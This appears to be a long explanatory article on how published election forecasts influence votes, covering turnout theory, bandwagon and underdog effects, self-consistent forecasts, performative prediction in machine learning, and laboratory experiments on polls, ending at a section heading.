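# How forecasts change the outcomes they predict: evidence from election polls and lessons for AI

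## How a published forecast can change a vote

An election forecast is a public estimate of how a vote will turn out, usually based on polls, which survey a sample of voters. Unlike the weather, voters can read a forecast about themselves before they act, and some may then stay at home or pick a different candidate. Donors, reporters and candidates read forecasts too. Researchers have argued since at least the 1940s about how often forecasts have any effect and whom they help. The same question arises for AI systems that make predictions for many people at once, and elections provide some of the best evidence on it.

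In the November 2026 election for the US House of Representatives, a team from Harvard and Caltech expected the Democrats to win about 54% of the votes cast for the two main parties, *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reported on election day. The website FiftyPlusOne put the chance of a Democratic majority at 98%. Five other forecasters and two prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability) gave chances of 84% to 96%, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). Two days after the vote, Morris projected that the Democrats would win 255 to 260 of the 435 seats.

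The forecasts came true, but they may still have influenced the vote, since a forecast can come true partly because people read it.

### Vote shares and win probabilities

The 54% vote share and the 98% win probability, which is the estimated chance that a side wins, describe the same expected election. To convert a vote share into a win probability, a forecaster has to estimate how wrong the vote share might be. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race has an expected share of 52%, with a margin of error of six points either way. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the candidate has about a 74% chance of finishing above 50%. With an expected share of 55%, the chance is about 95%, and if the margin of error also shrinks to one point, victory is all but certain.

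*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) gives the example of 55% with two different margins of error. It also notes that small differences in vote share generally go with very large differences in the chance of winning. The House forecast fits this pattern. District boundaries favoured the Republicans, so the Democrats needed a lead of about four points, or roughly 52% of the two-party vote, to win half the seats. Forecasters were nearly certain the Democrats would win, though they expected them to exceed that threshold by only about two points.

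Both numbers can be correct and still leave readers with different impressions. A reader may expect a fairly close contest after seeing 54%, but think the race is already decided after seeing 98%. Some people also mistake an 85% chance of winning for 85% of the vote. Forecasters who underestimate the error in polls make the leader's win probability too high. Westwood and colleagues blame this for the many 2016 forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a better than 90% chance of beating Donald Trump.

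### Whether to vote at all

The standard account of turnout comes from the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, who proposed in 1968 that a person should vote if

P × B + D > C.

Here P is the pivotal probability, the chance that one vote decides the result. B is what the person would gain if their side won, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the burden of voting, mostly time and trouble. In a large electorate the true P is close to zero whatever the forecast, so someone who calculated strictly would hardly ever vote to affect the result. But people act on the P they perceive, and they tend to overestimate very small chances.

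In an invented example, a voter values her side's victory at $1,000, her civic duty at $5 and her lost time at $10. She believes the race is close and guesses that she has a one in 100 chance of deciding it. P × B is then $10, the left side adds up to $15, and she votes. If she then reads that one side is 98% likely to win and lowers her guess to one in 1,000, the left side falls to $6 and she stays at home. Both guesses are far too high, but she still acts on them. A forecast can only change the decisions of people for whom the left side is close to the right, so her neighbour, who values civic duty at $20, votes either way.

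The formula doesn't determine which side loses more voters. Supporters of the leader may get complacent, as Clinton seems to have meant when she spoke after 2016 of people who thought the election was "in the bag". Supporters of the trailing side may give up. Game theorists have a reason to expect more complacency than despair, because a vote for the trailing side pushes the count towards a tie and is therefore slightly more likely to be decisive. Real voters may not reason this way.

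Voters also make one trip to vote in every race on their ballot. In 2026, forecasters were far less sure about the Senate than about the House. Their estimates of the Democrats' chances of winning the Senate ranged from about 50% to 82% (the Democrats won it, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported). A person in a state with a close Senate race had a reason to turn out even if the House looked settled.

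### Whom to vote for

A bandwagon effect occurs when a side gains support because pollsters or forecasters report that it is ahead or rising. The name comes from the wagon that carried the band in a circus procession, usually at the front (Marsh 1985, *Back on the Bandwagon*). People may join a bandwagon because they take popularity as a sign of quality, or because they like being on the winning side. An underdog effect occurs when a side gains support because pollsters or forecasters report that it is behind. People may support that side out of sympathy, or because they feel the contest has become unfair.

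Voters may respond differently to a party that is ahead than to one that is gaining support. Barnfield's *The Bandwagon Effect* found that people who saw polls with Joe Biden leading in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him. In the 2017 British election, people who saw polls with Labour's share growing became more likely to vote Labour. Labour was still behind at the time, so a poll report can help a losing party if it shows the gap narrowing.

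Strategic voting means voting for someone other than one's favourite because the favourite seems unable to win. It requires at least three candidates and some idea of how others will vote. Polls provide that idea, and *More than wishful thinking* (Meffert, Huber and colleagues, 2011) describes them as a signal that lets voters coordinate. A poll can change a strategic voter's choice by changing their belief about who can win, while their opinion of the candidates stays the same.

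### Candidates, donors, reporters and officials

A forecast can also change a vote by affecting how donors and reporters treat a candidate. In late June 2026, a new firm called Wedgewood Polls published a poll of the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Michigan that put State Senator Mallory McMorrow's support in single digits. McMorrow says that donations then "dried up" and that reporters began calling to ask about her leaving the race (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). She withdrew on 5 July, leaving voters a choice between Abdul El-Sayed and Haley Stevens (Gibbons, 2026, *Mallory McMorrow ends Senate campaign, narrowing Michigan Democratic primary*).

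The poll was fake. After an inquiry described in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026), Wedgewood admitted in October that it had made up nearly all of its data. By then, *The New York Times* and other outlets had been including Wedgewood's numbers in their polling averages for months.

Because the number was invented, it contained no information about voters, so any effect it had came from publication alone. But the main evidence that it had an effect is McMorrow's own account, and her campaign, which ended a month before the primary, may well have had other problems. The number could have hurt her campaign in stages. Donors would see her as hopeless and stop giving, the campaign could afford less advertising, reporters would write about the decline, and her supporters would start to consider voting strategically for one of the other two candidates.

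Candidates use good polls to promote themselves. The Society Pages, a sociology site, noted that Trump answered doubts about his fitness for office during the 2016 Republican primaries by pointing to his poll numbers. Traders also react to forecasts. On election night in 2018, a fault in the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House at 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that betting odds and US government bond yields both jumped while the error lasted.

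A forecast can change an election by influencing one official's decision. In October 2016 James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in a letter that the bureau had found more of Hillary Clinton's emails. In a passage printed by The Washington Times (2018), Comey later wrote that he had been working at a time when Clinton "was sure to be the next president". He thought it entirely possible that this had affected his decision, because he did not want to make her presidency look illegitimate by hiding the news, but he added, "I don't know". Some analysts think the letter cost Clinton the election. If they are right, and if Comey's guess about his motives is right, forecasts of a Clinton victory helped to bring about her defeat.

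### Forecasts that help or hurt their own accuracy

A forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing it pushes the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating when it pushes the outcome away. Both kinds also occur outside politics. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and so gets the click. A traffic service that predicts an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it.

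An election forecast can be either. If a candidate is reported to be ahead and gains votes because of it, the forecast is self-fulfilling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has an example of the opposite, in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and makes the result closer. It also matters which number one checks. A candidate who would have won 54% and slips to 52% because of complacency has made the forecast of the vote share wrong, while anyone who forecast a win still looks right. (Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that under fairly mild conditions a forecaster can allow for such reactions and publish a number that still comes true.)

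### Reactions that cancel

Different readers can react to the same forecast in opposite ways, which makes its influence hard to see in an election result. In a hypothetical electorate of a million people who all intend to vote, 520,000 support candidate A and 480,000 support candidate B. After a pollster publishes those figures, 30,000 of A's supporters decide that A is safe and stay at home, while 15,000 of B's supporters switch to A because A is ahead. Each abstention reduces A's lead by one vote and each switch increases it by two, so the margin stays at 40,000. A gets 505,000 votes, still about 52%, and B gets 465,000. The result matches the poll even though the poll changed what 45,000 people did.

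Averaging over several elections can hide effects in the same way. In Barnfield's data, American voters moved away from the side that was doing well while British voters moved towards it, so pooling the two groups would show a smaller effect than either group does alone.

Different reactions to a poll can produce the same change in the result. Suppose candidate A's margin over candidate B grows by 20,000 votes after a poll. 10,000 people could have switched from B to A, 20,000 more A supporters could have turned out, or 20,000 B supporters could have stayed home. Turnout would be unchanged in the first case, higher in the second and lower in the third, so turnout figures help distinguish them. They don't help distinguish people who switched to join the winners from people who switched for strategic reasons.

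*On public opinion polls and voters' turnout* describes a laboratory election in which polls produced a bandwagon effect through turnout, without anyone having to change sides. Game theory predicts the opposite, and the paper attributes the result to people's mistaken beliefs about their chance of casting the deciding vote. How to weaken a forecast's effect depends on the mechanism. Publishing vote shares instead of win probabilities might make the leader's supporters less complacent, but it would do little about strategic voters, who only want to know which candidates could still win.

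### An old worry

Concern about these effects is older than modern polling. *Puck*, an American humour magazine, ran a cartoon about political bandwagons in 1884. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

George Gallup began his representative polls in the 1930s, and politicians soon objected. Walter Pierce, a congressman from Oregon, introduced several bills to investigate or curb polls and argued against them in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1940. Gallup and his co-author Saul Rae replied in the same issue, as the political science site Good Authority recounts. *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet for soldiers, gives the pollsters' usual argument that if voters flocked to the leader, the leader should keep gaining as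 the campaign went on, which had not been the pattern in past campaigns. In 1936 a famous magazine poll had Alf Landon winning by a landslide, and he lost badly. In 1944, 71% of voters expected Franklin Roosevelt to win, but only about 53% of civilian voters chose him.

This is good evidence against a stampede, but only weak evidence against smaller effects or effects that offset each other. The same pamphlet mentions a 1940 study of Erie County, Ohio, in which a few people who changed their minds during the campaign said the polls had influenced them.

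The social psychologist Floyd Allport took a different view in *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* (1940). He accepted that people tend to follow a majority, but pointed out that politicians had always claimed to have the majority behind them, and that polls at least replaced the claim with a fact. Allport thought the real danger was "pluralistic ignorance", in which people do not know what their fellow citizens think and so believe whatever a campaign tells them. Polls can only correct this if they are accurate, he added, and Wedgewood's were not.

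### Why elections make a good test

Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction, which means prediction that influences what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives voters who react to an election forecast as an example. Related questions come up in AI safety about oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions but can still change the world if people act on their answers.

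Elections are a practical setting for studying how forecasts change outcomes. Forecasts are public, so anyone can check what they were and when they appeared. The vote takes place on a fixed date and officials count the ballots, so there is little dispute about the outcome. Researchers can also compare countries that impose a poll blackout, a period before a vote when publishing polls is illegal, with countries that do not.

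Elections are unusual in other ways. Ballots are secret, so nobody can match what a person read with how that person voted, and researchers have to rely on what people report or on comparisons between places. The result also depends on millions of voters, each of whom has little to lose by ignoring the forecast. An oracle's answer might go to one person with a great deal to decide, whose position would be more like Comey's than an ordinary voter's.

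## Whether a forecast that moves voters can still come true

Oskar Morgenstern thought that a forecast could not come true if it changed people's behavior. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, many economists of the 1920s hoped to chart the economy with new statistical methods, but Morgenstern thought they could not succeed. In his view, better data would not help, because publishing a forecast changes what people buy and sell, which makes the forecast wrong.

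*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher R. C. Buck. An economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. The economist could allow for this by forecasting a smaller fall. But then fewer growers would switch, so the new forecast would be wrong too, and each correction seems to need another.

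### The replies of 1954

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with votes. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cannot affect events because the people concerned never see them. They assumed that a forecaster can make a correct private prediction and asked whether a correct public prediction also exists.

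Whether a forecast that moves voters can still come true depends on the response function, which gives the actual outcome for each forecast that might be published. If this function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Such a forecast is self-consistent, or in mathematical terms, a fixed point of the response function.

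For a single number, such as one candidate's share of the vote, a drawing is enough for the proof. The drawing is a square with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting vote share up the side, on the same scale. Forecast and result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because nobody can get less than 0%, and ends on or below it, because nobody can get more than 100%. An unbroken line between those two points has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For several numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties, the proof uses a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

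Suppose a candidate would get 52% if nobody published a forecast, and gets

52 + b(f − 50)

if a pollster publishes a forecast of f%. A positive b stands for a bandwagon effect and a negative b for an underdog effect or for complacency among the leader's supporters. A forecast of a tie changes nothing.

If a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, and each point that a published forecast is above 50% changes the result by b points, then with b = 0.3, publishing 52% produces 52.6%. The private prediction is therefore wrong once it becomes public. Publishing 52.6% produces 52.78%, and publishing that produces about 52.83%. The corrections keep shrinking as the forecast approaches about 52.9%, which is self-consistent because publishing it produces the same result. With b = −0.3, publishing 52% produces 51.4%, and the self-consistent forecast is about 51.5%. In general,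 the self-consistent forecast is 50 + 2/(1 − b), so a forecaster who knows b can calculate it in one step.

Solving directly for the correct forecast also works where repeated correction fails. With b = −1.5, publishing 52% produces 49%, and the candidate loses. Publishing 49% produces 53.5%, publishing 53.5% produces 46.75%, and the errors keep growing. But a forecast of 50.8% would come true, and the candidate would win. Morgenstern's endless corrections are a problem for someone who searches for the forecast by trial and error, but they don't prove that no correct forecast exists.

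A forecast that comes true can also have had a large effect on the vote. With b = 0.9, the self-consistent forecast is 70% for a candidate whom 52% would have supported without a forecast.

### More than one forecast that would come true

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. Suppose a centrist runs against one candidate from the left and one from the right. If the forecast gives her 20% or less, many of her supporters decide she can't win and vote strategically for somebody else, which leaves her with 10%. If it gives her 30% or more, people who prefer her to the rival they fear decide she is worth a vote, and she gets 40%. Between 20% and 30%, each extra point in the forecast adds three points to her result.

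The response function is then roughly S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and it crosses the diagonal three times, so forecasts of 10%, 25% and 40% would each come true. With 40% she probably wins, since her two opponents share the other 60%. Any of the three forecasts would look accurate when checked against the count, but by choosing which one to publish, the forecaster in effect chooses the result.

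The forecast of 25% would be hard to hit in practice. If the pollster publishes 26%, the candidate gets 28%, and if it publishes 24%, she gets 22%. If each new poll measured voters' reaction to the last one, a one-point error would grow until she ended up at 40% or 10%. Small errors near those two numbers don't matter, because small changes in the forecast there don't change her share of the vote.

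There can be several self-consistent forecasts only if, somewhere in the range, raising the forecast by one point raises the result by at least one point. A bandwagon effect of b = 0.3 is much too weak for this. Strategic voting is a more likely cause than a liking for winners, because many voters may abandon a candidate at about the same level of forecast support.

### Ten voters, whole numbers and jumps

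Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of continuity. Karl Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous. In Harel's example of a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 60% or 70% but not 62.4%. Øfsti and Østerberg added that newspapers round their figures and that readers would hardly notice the difference between 42.88% and 43%.

Rounding can remove every self-consistent forecast. In the example with b = −0.3, this happens if pollsters publish only whole numbers. A forecast of 51% leads to a result of 51.7%, which rounds to 52%, and a forecast of 52% leads to a result of 51.4%, which rounds to 51%. No whole-number forecast comes true, although 52% is wrong by only 0.6 points.

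The resulting error is limited to about the size of the steps. If the real response always stays within a tenth of a point of some continuous curve, then some forecast is accurate to within a tenth of a point. The objection has some force in a town of ten voters, where one vote is ten percentage points, but an error of one vote is negligible in an electorate of a million.

The dispute still went on for years. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow wrote to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book and thought this objection missed the point. Barrow was right about what the theorem requires, but an election forecast can be useful without being exact.

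Large jumps are a more serious problem, and people react sharply to some thresholds. Henshel, another critic whom Harel discusses, points to shops that charge $39.99 because they expect to lose customers at $40. For voters, the obvious threshold is 50%. Suppose any forecast below 50% alarms a candidate's supporters and she gets 53%, while any forecast of 50% or more makes them complacent and she gets 48%. Then no forecast can come true, and the closest, 50%, is wrong by two points.

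Only downward jumps like this one can rule out a correct forecast. If the jump were upward, so that she got 47% after any forecast below 50% and 53% after any other, a forecast of either 47% or 53% would come true. For a forecaster who only wants to be right, sudden complacency is therefore a bigger risk than a sudden bandwagon.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) replaced the single market of the 1954 model with a whole economy under uncertainty. He concluded that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

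### Whether anyone can know the response function

A self-consistent forecast is of little use if forecasters can't find it. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that anyone able to make a correct private prediction must already know how people form their expectations and act on them, and that this is also enough to work out how people will react to a public prediction.

The argument applies better to an economist with a theory of the wheat market than to a pollster. Pollsters can make an unpublished forecast by asking people how they will vote, without knowing their reasons, but they can't tell from the answers what the same people would do after reading the poll.

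Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster also has to know how many people will believe the forecast. If half the voters in the example with b = 0.3 ignored polls, b would fall to 0.15 and the self-consistent forecast to about 52.4%. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct public forecast may exist without forecasters ever learning what it is.

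Adjusting a forecast for voters' reactions can make it less accurate if the pollster misjudges those reactions. Suppose a pollster believes that b is 0.3 and publishes 52.9%, when b is really −0.3. The candidate gets about 51.1%, so the forecast is wrong by about 1.8 points. The unadjusted forecast of 52% would have been wrong by only 0.6 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so the pollster could hardly tell from a single election which value of b was right.

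Palacio-Vera argues that the forecaster needs to know less in some groups than in others. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" if they do the same as others, like savers in a bank run. In his model, people learn from their mistakes, and if there are enough hermits, the group settles on the same outcome whatever the forecaster publishes. A prediction that would be correct if kept private is then also correct when published. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private prediction is possible, and the forecaster's main problem is being believed. The result for hermits may not apply well to elections, because voters get few chances to learn how a national vote turns out.

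Harel doubts that a forecaster can always know the reaction even in principle, because people are inventive. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that can. Nobody could have included that reaction in the response function, since predicting the invention in detail would have meant inventing it. Harel also notes that a few people trying to prove a forecast wrong hardly matter in a large electorate, but one official whose yes-or-no decision is being forecast can read the forecast and do the opposite.

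### Voters who calculate

The value of b in these examples is invented. Game theorists try to derive the reaction from the pivotal probability. *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout* (Andersen and Jensen, 2010) summarises two such models of pre-election polls, one by Goeree and Großer and the other by Taylor and Yildirim. In both, a poll that reveals which side is larger brings out more of the smaller side's supporters, while the larger side's supporters rely on one another to vote. Society is worse off because the majority wins less often and because total turnout rises, so more people bear the burden of voting. This would be a negative b in the earlier formula. The laboratory election in *On public opinion polls and voters' turnout* showed the opposite effect, so experiments still have to determine the sign of b.

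An exit poll, which asks people how they have just voted, can change behaviour if it is published before voting ends. In June 2009 Danes voted on whether daughters should have equal rights to the throne. The proposal needed a majority and the support of 40% of all eligible voters. In the afternoon a television channel published an exit poll predicting that only 37.9% of eligible voters would vote yes. Turnout then rose, and the final figure was 45.1%. In a front-page headline, the newspaper *Politiken* credited the exit poll with saving the reform.

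Andersen and Jensen argue that this may have been a mistake. The newspaper compared the evening with the afternoon, but it should have compared the whole day with a day without an exit poll. People who expect an exit poll have a reason to wait for it, because it may save them the trip. Some of the evening's voters might otherwise have voted in the morning.

In the model's simplest case, a proposal has two supporters and needs one vote. Suppose each supporter's cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the full value of winning. Without an exit poll, each votes if their cost is below half that value, because the other then has an even chance of staying at home. If they expect an exit poll at midday, both do better to wait, in case the other votes early. The poll therefore finds no votes, and in the afternoon each votes if their cost is below half the value of winning,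 as they would have without a poll. Turnout jumps after the poll comes out, but the poll has changed only when people vote.

Expecting an exit poll can also encourage people to vote early. When a proposal needs several votes to pass, a supporter may vote in the morning so that the poll will show other supporters that they can win. Andersen and Jensen find that exit polls can raise or lower turnout overall.

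This complicates the response function, because the result depends on both the number forecasters publish and what voters expect them to do. If the 52% in the earlier example came from a country where voters expect polls, the result might be different in a country without them.

### Stable models and optimal models

Research on performative prediction began in 2020 with a paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues. The 1954 papers dealt with a single public number, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each of many people from data about them. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default on a loan, the bank may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely.

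Such a model will usually make some errors, so researchers judge how small they are in two ways. A model is performatively stable if no other available model would have made smaller errors on the data that appeared after the bank started using it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest errors when the bank judges each model on the data that using that model would produce.

A stable model may be far from optimal. Suppose a bank's model rates everyone in a district as a high risk, the bank charges them high interest, and many of them default. The defaults then match the model's predictions. Another model might have led to lower interest, fewer defaults and smaller errors, but the bank can't learn this from its records because it never tried that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

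Stability is also easier to check than optimality. The bank can collect new data, retrain the model and see whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that to confirm a model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that using it would produce.

Companies already retrain their models when the data change, and under some conditions this leads to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

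ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much the slope of the error curve changes when the data change, and γ how sharply that curve bends around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Similarly, in the vote-share example, each correction leaves 30% of the error when b = 0.3 and makes the error 50% larger when b = −1.5.

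A strong reaction also increases the amount of data needed to describe a forecast's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, lists of possible outcomes that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When the strength of the reaction, L, is below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². This is about twice the usual amount at L = 0.3 and 100 times at L = 0.9. At L = 1 or above, no method can guarantee sets that are both reliable and informative.

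### Calibrated forecasts and what they leave out

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the 1954 question of whether a correct public forecast exists and also asked how a forecaster could find one. His standard is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. He also requires calibration within many groups of people at once, which researchers call multicalibration. He proves that a forecaster can always get as close to this as desired, with reasonable amounts of data and computing, however people react. Their response can change abruptly as the forecast changes, and the forecaster does not need to know in advance how they will respond.

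The method uses algorithms that computer scientists designed for a harder task, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Before each forecast, one of these algorithms, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast that makes this weighted sum zero. The next outcome then can't add to an error that has already built up in one direction. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules the algorithm has used and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

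Choosing the forecast at random deals with jumps in the result. In the earlier example, the candidate got 53% if the forecast was below 50%, and 48% otherwise. If a pollster published 49.9% two times out of five and 50% the other times, the result would average 50%. The forecasts would be almost exactly right on average, although each would be wrong by two or three points.

Perdomo's result largely answers the objection that nobody can know the response function, but only for forecasters who make many forecasts and see how each turns out. A hospital that predicts heart disease for thousands of patients could use the method, but a pollster who covers one presidential election every four years could not. The guarantee for new cases also assumes that people keep reacting the same way, so Harel's engineer would still defeat it.

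Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be nearly useless. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A calibrated forecaster has to switch at random between 50% and a number just above it. The event then happens half the time, as forecast, but nobody can predict when. The average squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst possible here. If the forecaster always announced 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01.

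The forecast of 0% is slightly miscalibrated but far more accurate than the calibrated forecast, because publishing it nearly prevents the event. Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts of this kind are performatively stable, and this example shows that they need not be optimal. A forecast of 100% would have the same small error as the forecast of 0%, but would make the event almost certain. If the event were a student leaving school without graduating, a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

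## Experiments in laboratories, surveys and simulated campaigns

Theory doesn't determine b, which measures how strongly voters react to a poll and in which direction. Experimenters can estimate it by showing a poll to a randomly chosen group and withholding it from everyone else in the study. If the two groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the poll caused the difference.

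*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022) describes the findings on the bandwagon effect as mixed. The findings probably differ partly because researchers have measured different things. In laboratory elections, people pay a small fee to vote and earn money if their side wins. In survey experiments, people read a poll and state how they would vote in a real election. In simulated campaigns, they can look up information about the parties before casting a mock vote.

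### Paying to vote

According to the game-theory models, a poll should bring out more of the smaller side's supporters. *What makes voters turn out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 198 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each group of nine held 20 elections between red and blue. Before each election, a coin toss selected a jar holding either two red balls and one blue or two blue balls and one red. Everyone drew a ball from it, put it back, and earned $2 if that colour won. Voting cost 25 cents in half of the elections and 50 cents in the rest.

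Some groups learned nothing more before voting. In others, the researchers announced which jar it was, so people knew which colour probably had more supporters. The remaining groups polled their members on whether and how they would vote, and everyone in the group saw the totals before the election.

In the groups that knew the jar, the larger side voted more than the smaller side, although the model predicted the opposite:

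| Cost of voting | Larger side, predicted | Larger side, observed | Smaller side, predicted | Smaller side, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 70% | 63% | 100% | 38% |
| 50 cents | 19% | 52% | 39% | 27% |

Groups that polled themselves behaved similarly. When voting cost 25 cents, 58% of the side that led the poll voted, compared with 40% of the other side. Nobody could switch sides, so the leading side could gain only through turnout.

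The models correctly predict that people who expect to lose badly tend to stay at home. Agranov and colleagues asked everyone to predict the result before voting. Between 22% and 29% of those who expected their colour to lose by two votes or more voted, depending on what their group knew, compared with 46% to 62% of those who expected a close result. But the models also predict that people who expect an easy win will stay at home, since their votes are unlikely to matter, and in the last ten elections about half of these people voted. Their forecasts were fairly accurate unless the margin was very large, so they had not simply mistaken safe elections for close ones.

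Agranov and colleagues suggest that many people enjoy voting for the winner. They estimated how much this pleasure would have to be worth to explain each person's choices, and the amounts ranged from close to nothing to about a dollar, half the prize for winning. People who voted and won in one election were also more likely to vote in the next, while people who won without voting were not.

Esteban Klor and Eyal Winter, in *On public opinion polls and voters' turnout*, instead blame voters' mistaken beliefs about whether their own votes will be decisive. Participants in their experiment belonged to two teams and sometimes knew the exact size of each. This information raised turnout in the larger team relative to the smaller one, but only when the teams were almost equal. In surveys before and after the experimental elections, members of the slightly larger team showed these mistaken beliefs.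 Klor and Winter then looked at US elections for governor between 1990 and 2005. In close races, but not in lopsided ones, the party leading in the polls won by more than the polls had predicted. This fits their experiment, though polls can also miss a margin for reasons unrelated to their influence on voters.

If people only misjudge their chance of casting the deciding vote, the leader's advantage in turnout should disappear once the lead is large, whereas it should persist if they like voting for winners. Agranov's participants kept voting when they expected an easy win, which favours the second explanation, but the groups were small and both explanations may well be true.

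Agranov and colleagues, however, mention an experiment by David Levine and Thomas Palfrey in which turnout was slightly higher on the smaller side. With nine voters, the smaller side's turnout was 44% against 40% for the larger side under one division of supporters, and 48% against 45% under the other. Each person had a different cost of voting and knew only their own.

### Whether polls leave voters better off

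The models also predict that polls harm voters as a group, but Agranov and colleagues found no such harm. The more common colour in the jar won 74% of elections without polls, 83% when groups polled themselves and 91% when everyone knew which jar was in use. Total earnings, after subtracting the cost of voting, did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Jens Großer and Arthur Schram (2010) got a more mixed result when they told people exactly how many supporters each side had. According to Agranov and colleagues, this generally raised turnout. It reduced total earnings when the two sides were nearly equal, probably because many people then paid to cast votes that cancelled out, but not when one side was clearly larger. The larger side voted more here too, but according to Klor and Winter the difference was not statistically significant.

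All these results come from very small electorates. In a group of nine, one vote often decides the result. Agranov and colleagues cite an estimate that in elections to the US Congress, only about one vote in 100,000 goes to a candidate who ties or wins by a single vote. A preference for voting with the winner could still matter in elections that large, because it does not depend on the chance of casting the deciding vote. A mistaken belief about that chance could also matter, if voters in large electorates make the same mistake.

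### Polls selected to favour one candidate

The polls in these experiments were honest, but a real campaign or newspaper can publicise only the polls it likes. Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, in *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, studied this with 375 people at British universities. Groups of 15 held three practice elections and then 15 real ones between two candidates, K and J. Voters earned more if the winner's political position was close to their own, and also if the winner had a high quality score, a random number between 1 and 120. Seven voters in each group knew both candidates' quality, and the other eight had to guess it from the polls.

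Before each election, the researchers took five polls of four voters each. In some groups they published only the two polls that were best for K. These polls were real, but the selection made K look more popular than he was.

K's share of the vote was 16 percentage points higher in these groups than in groups that saw all five polls. In a second experiment, the comparison groups saw two polls chosen at random, and the difference was 8.6 points. In a third, the researchers explained in advance exactly how they would select the polls, and K's share was still 6.1 points higher than in groups that saw all five. He also won 64% of the elections, compared with 57% in the groups that saw all five, though that difference could be due to chance.

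Voters in the third experiment allowed for the bias, but not enough. The published polls gave K an average of 74.5%, and voters expected him to get 68.7%. He got about 65.5%, compared with about 59.4% where people saw every poll. Boukouras and colleagues think voters used the polls as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjusted too little. Voters saw the true result after every election, but there was little sign that the effect wore off with experience.

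The seven informed voters did not need polls, because they could work out which candidate would earn them more. In the first experiment, however, they voted for K against their own interest in 20% of their decisions when they saw the selected polls and in only 9% when they saw all five, which looks like a bandwagon effect. After the researchers explained the selection, the figures were almost the same, at 9.1% and 8.8%. Most of the remaining effect therefore seems to have come from uninformed voters, who needed the polls and misread them.

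The mistake cost voters money. In the first experiment, J was the better candidate but lost in 12 of 60 elections when people saw the selected polls, and in none when they saw all five. When people were given an explanation of the bias, this happened in four of 75 elections, so the explanation reduced the harm without removing it. The readers of Wedgewood's invented polls had no such explanation. Some political scientists had expected people to resent the selection and vote against K, but Boukouras and colleagues saw no sign of that.

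### A vote over $1,200

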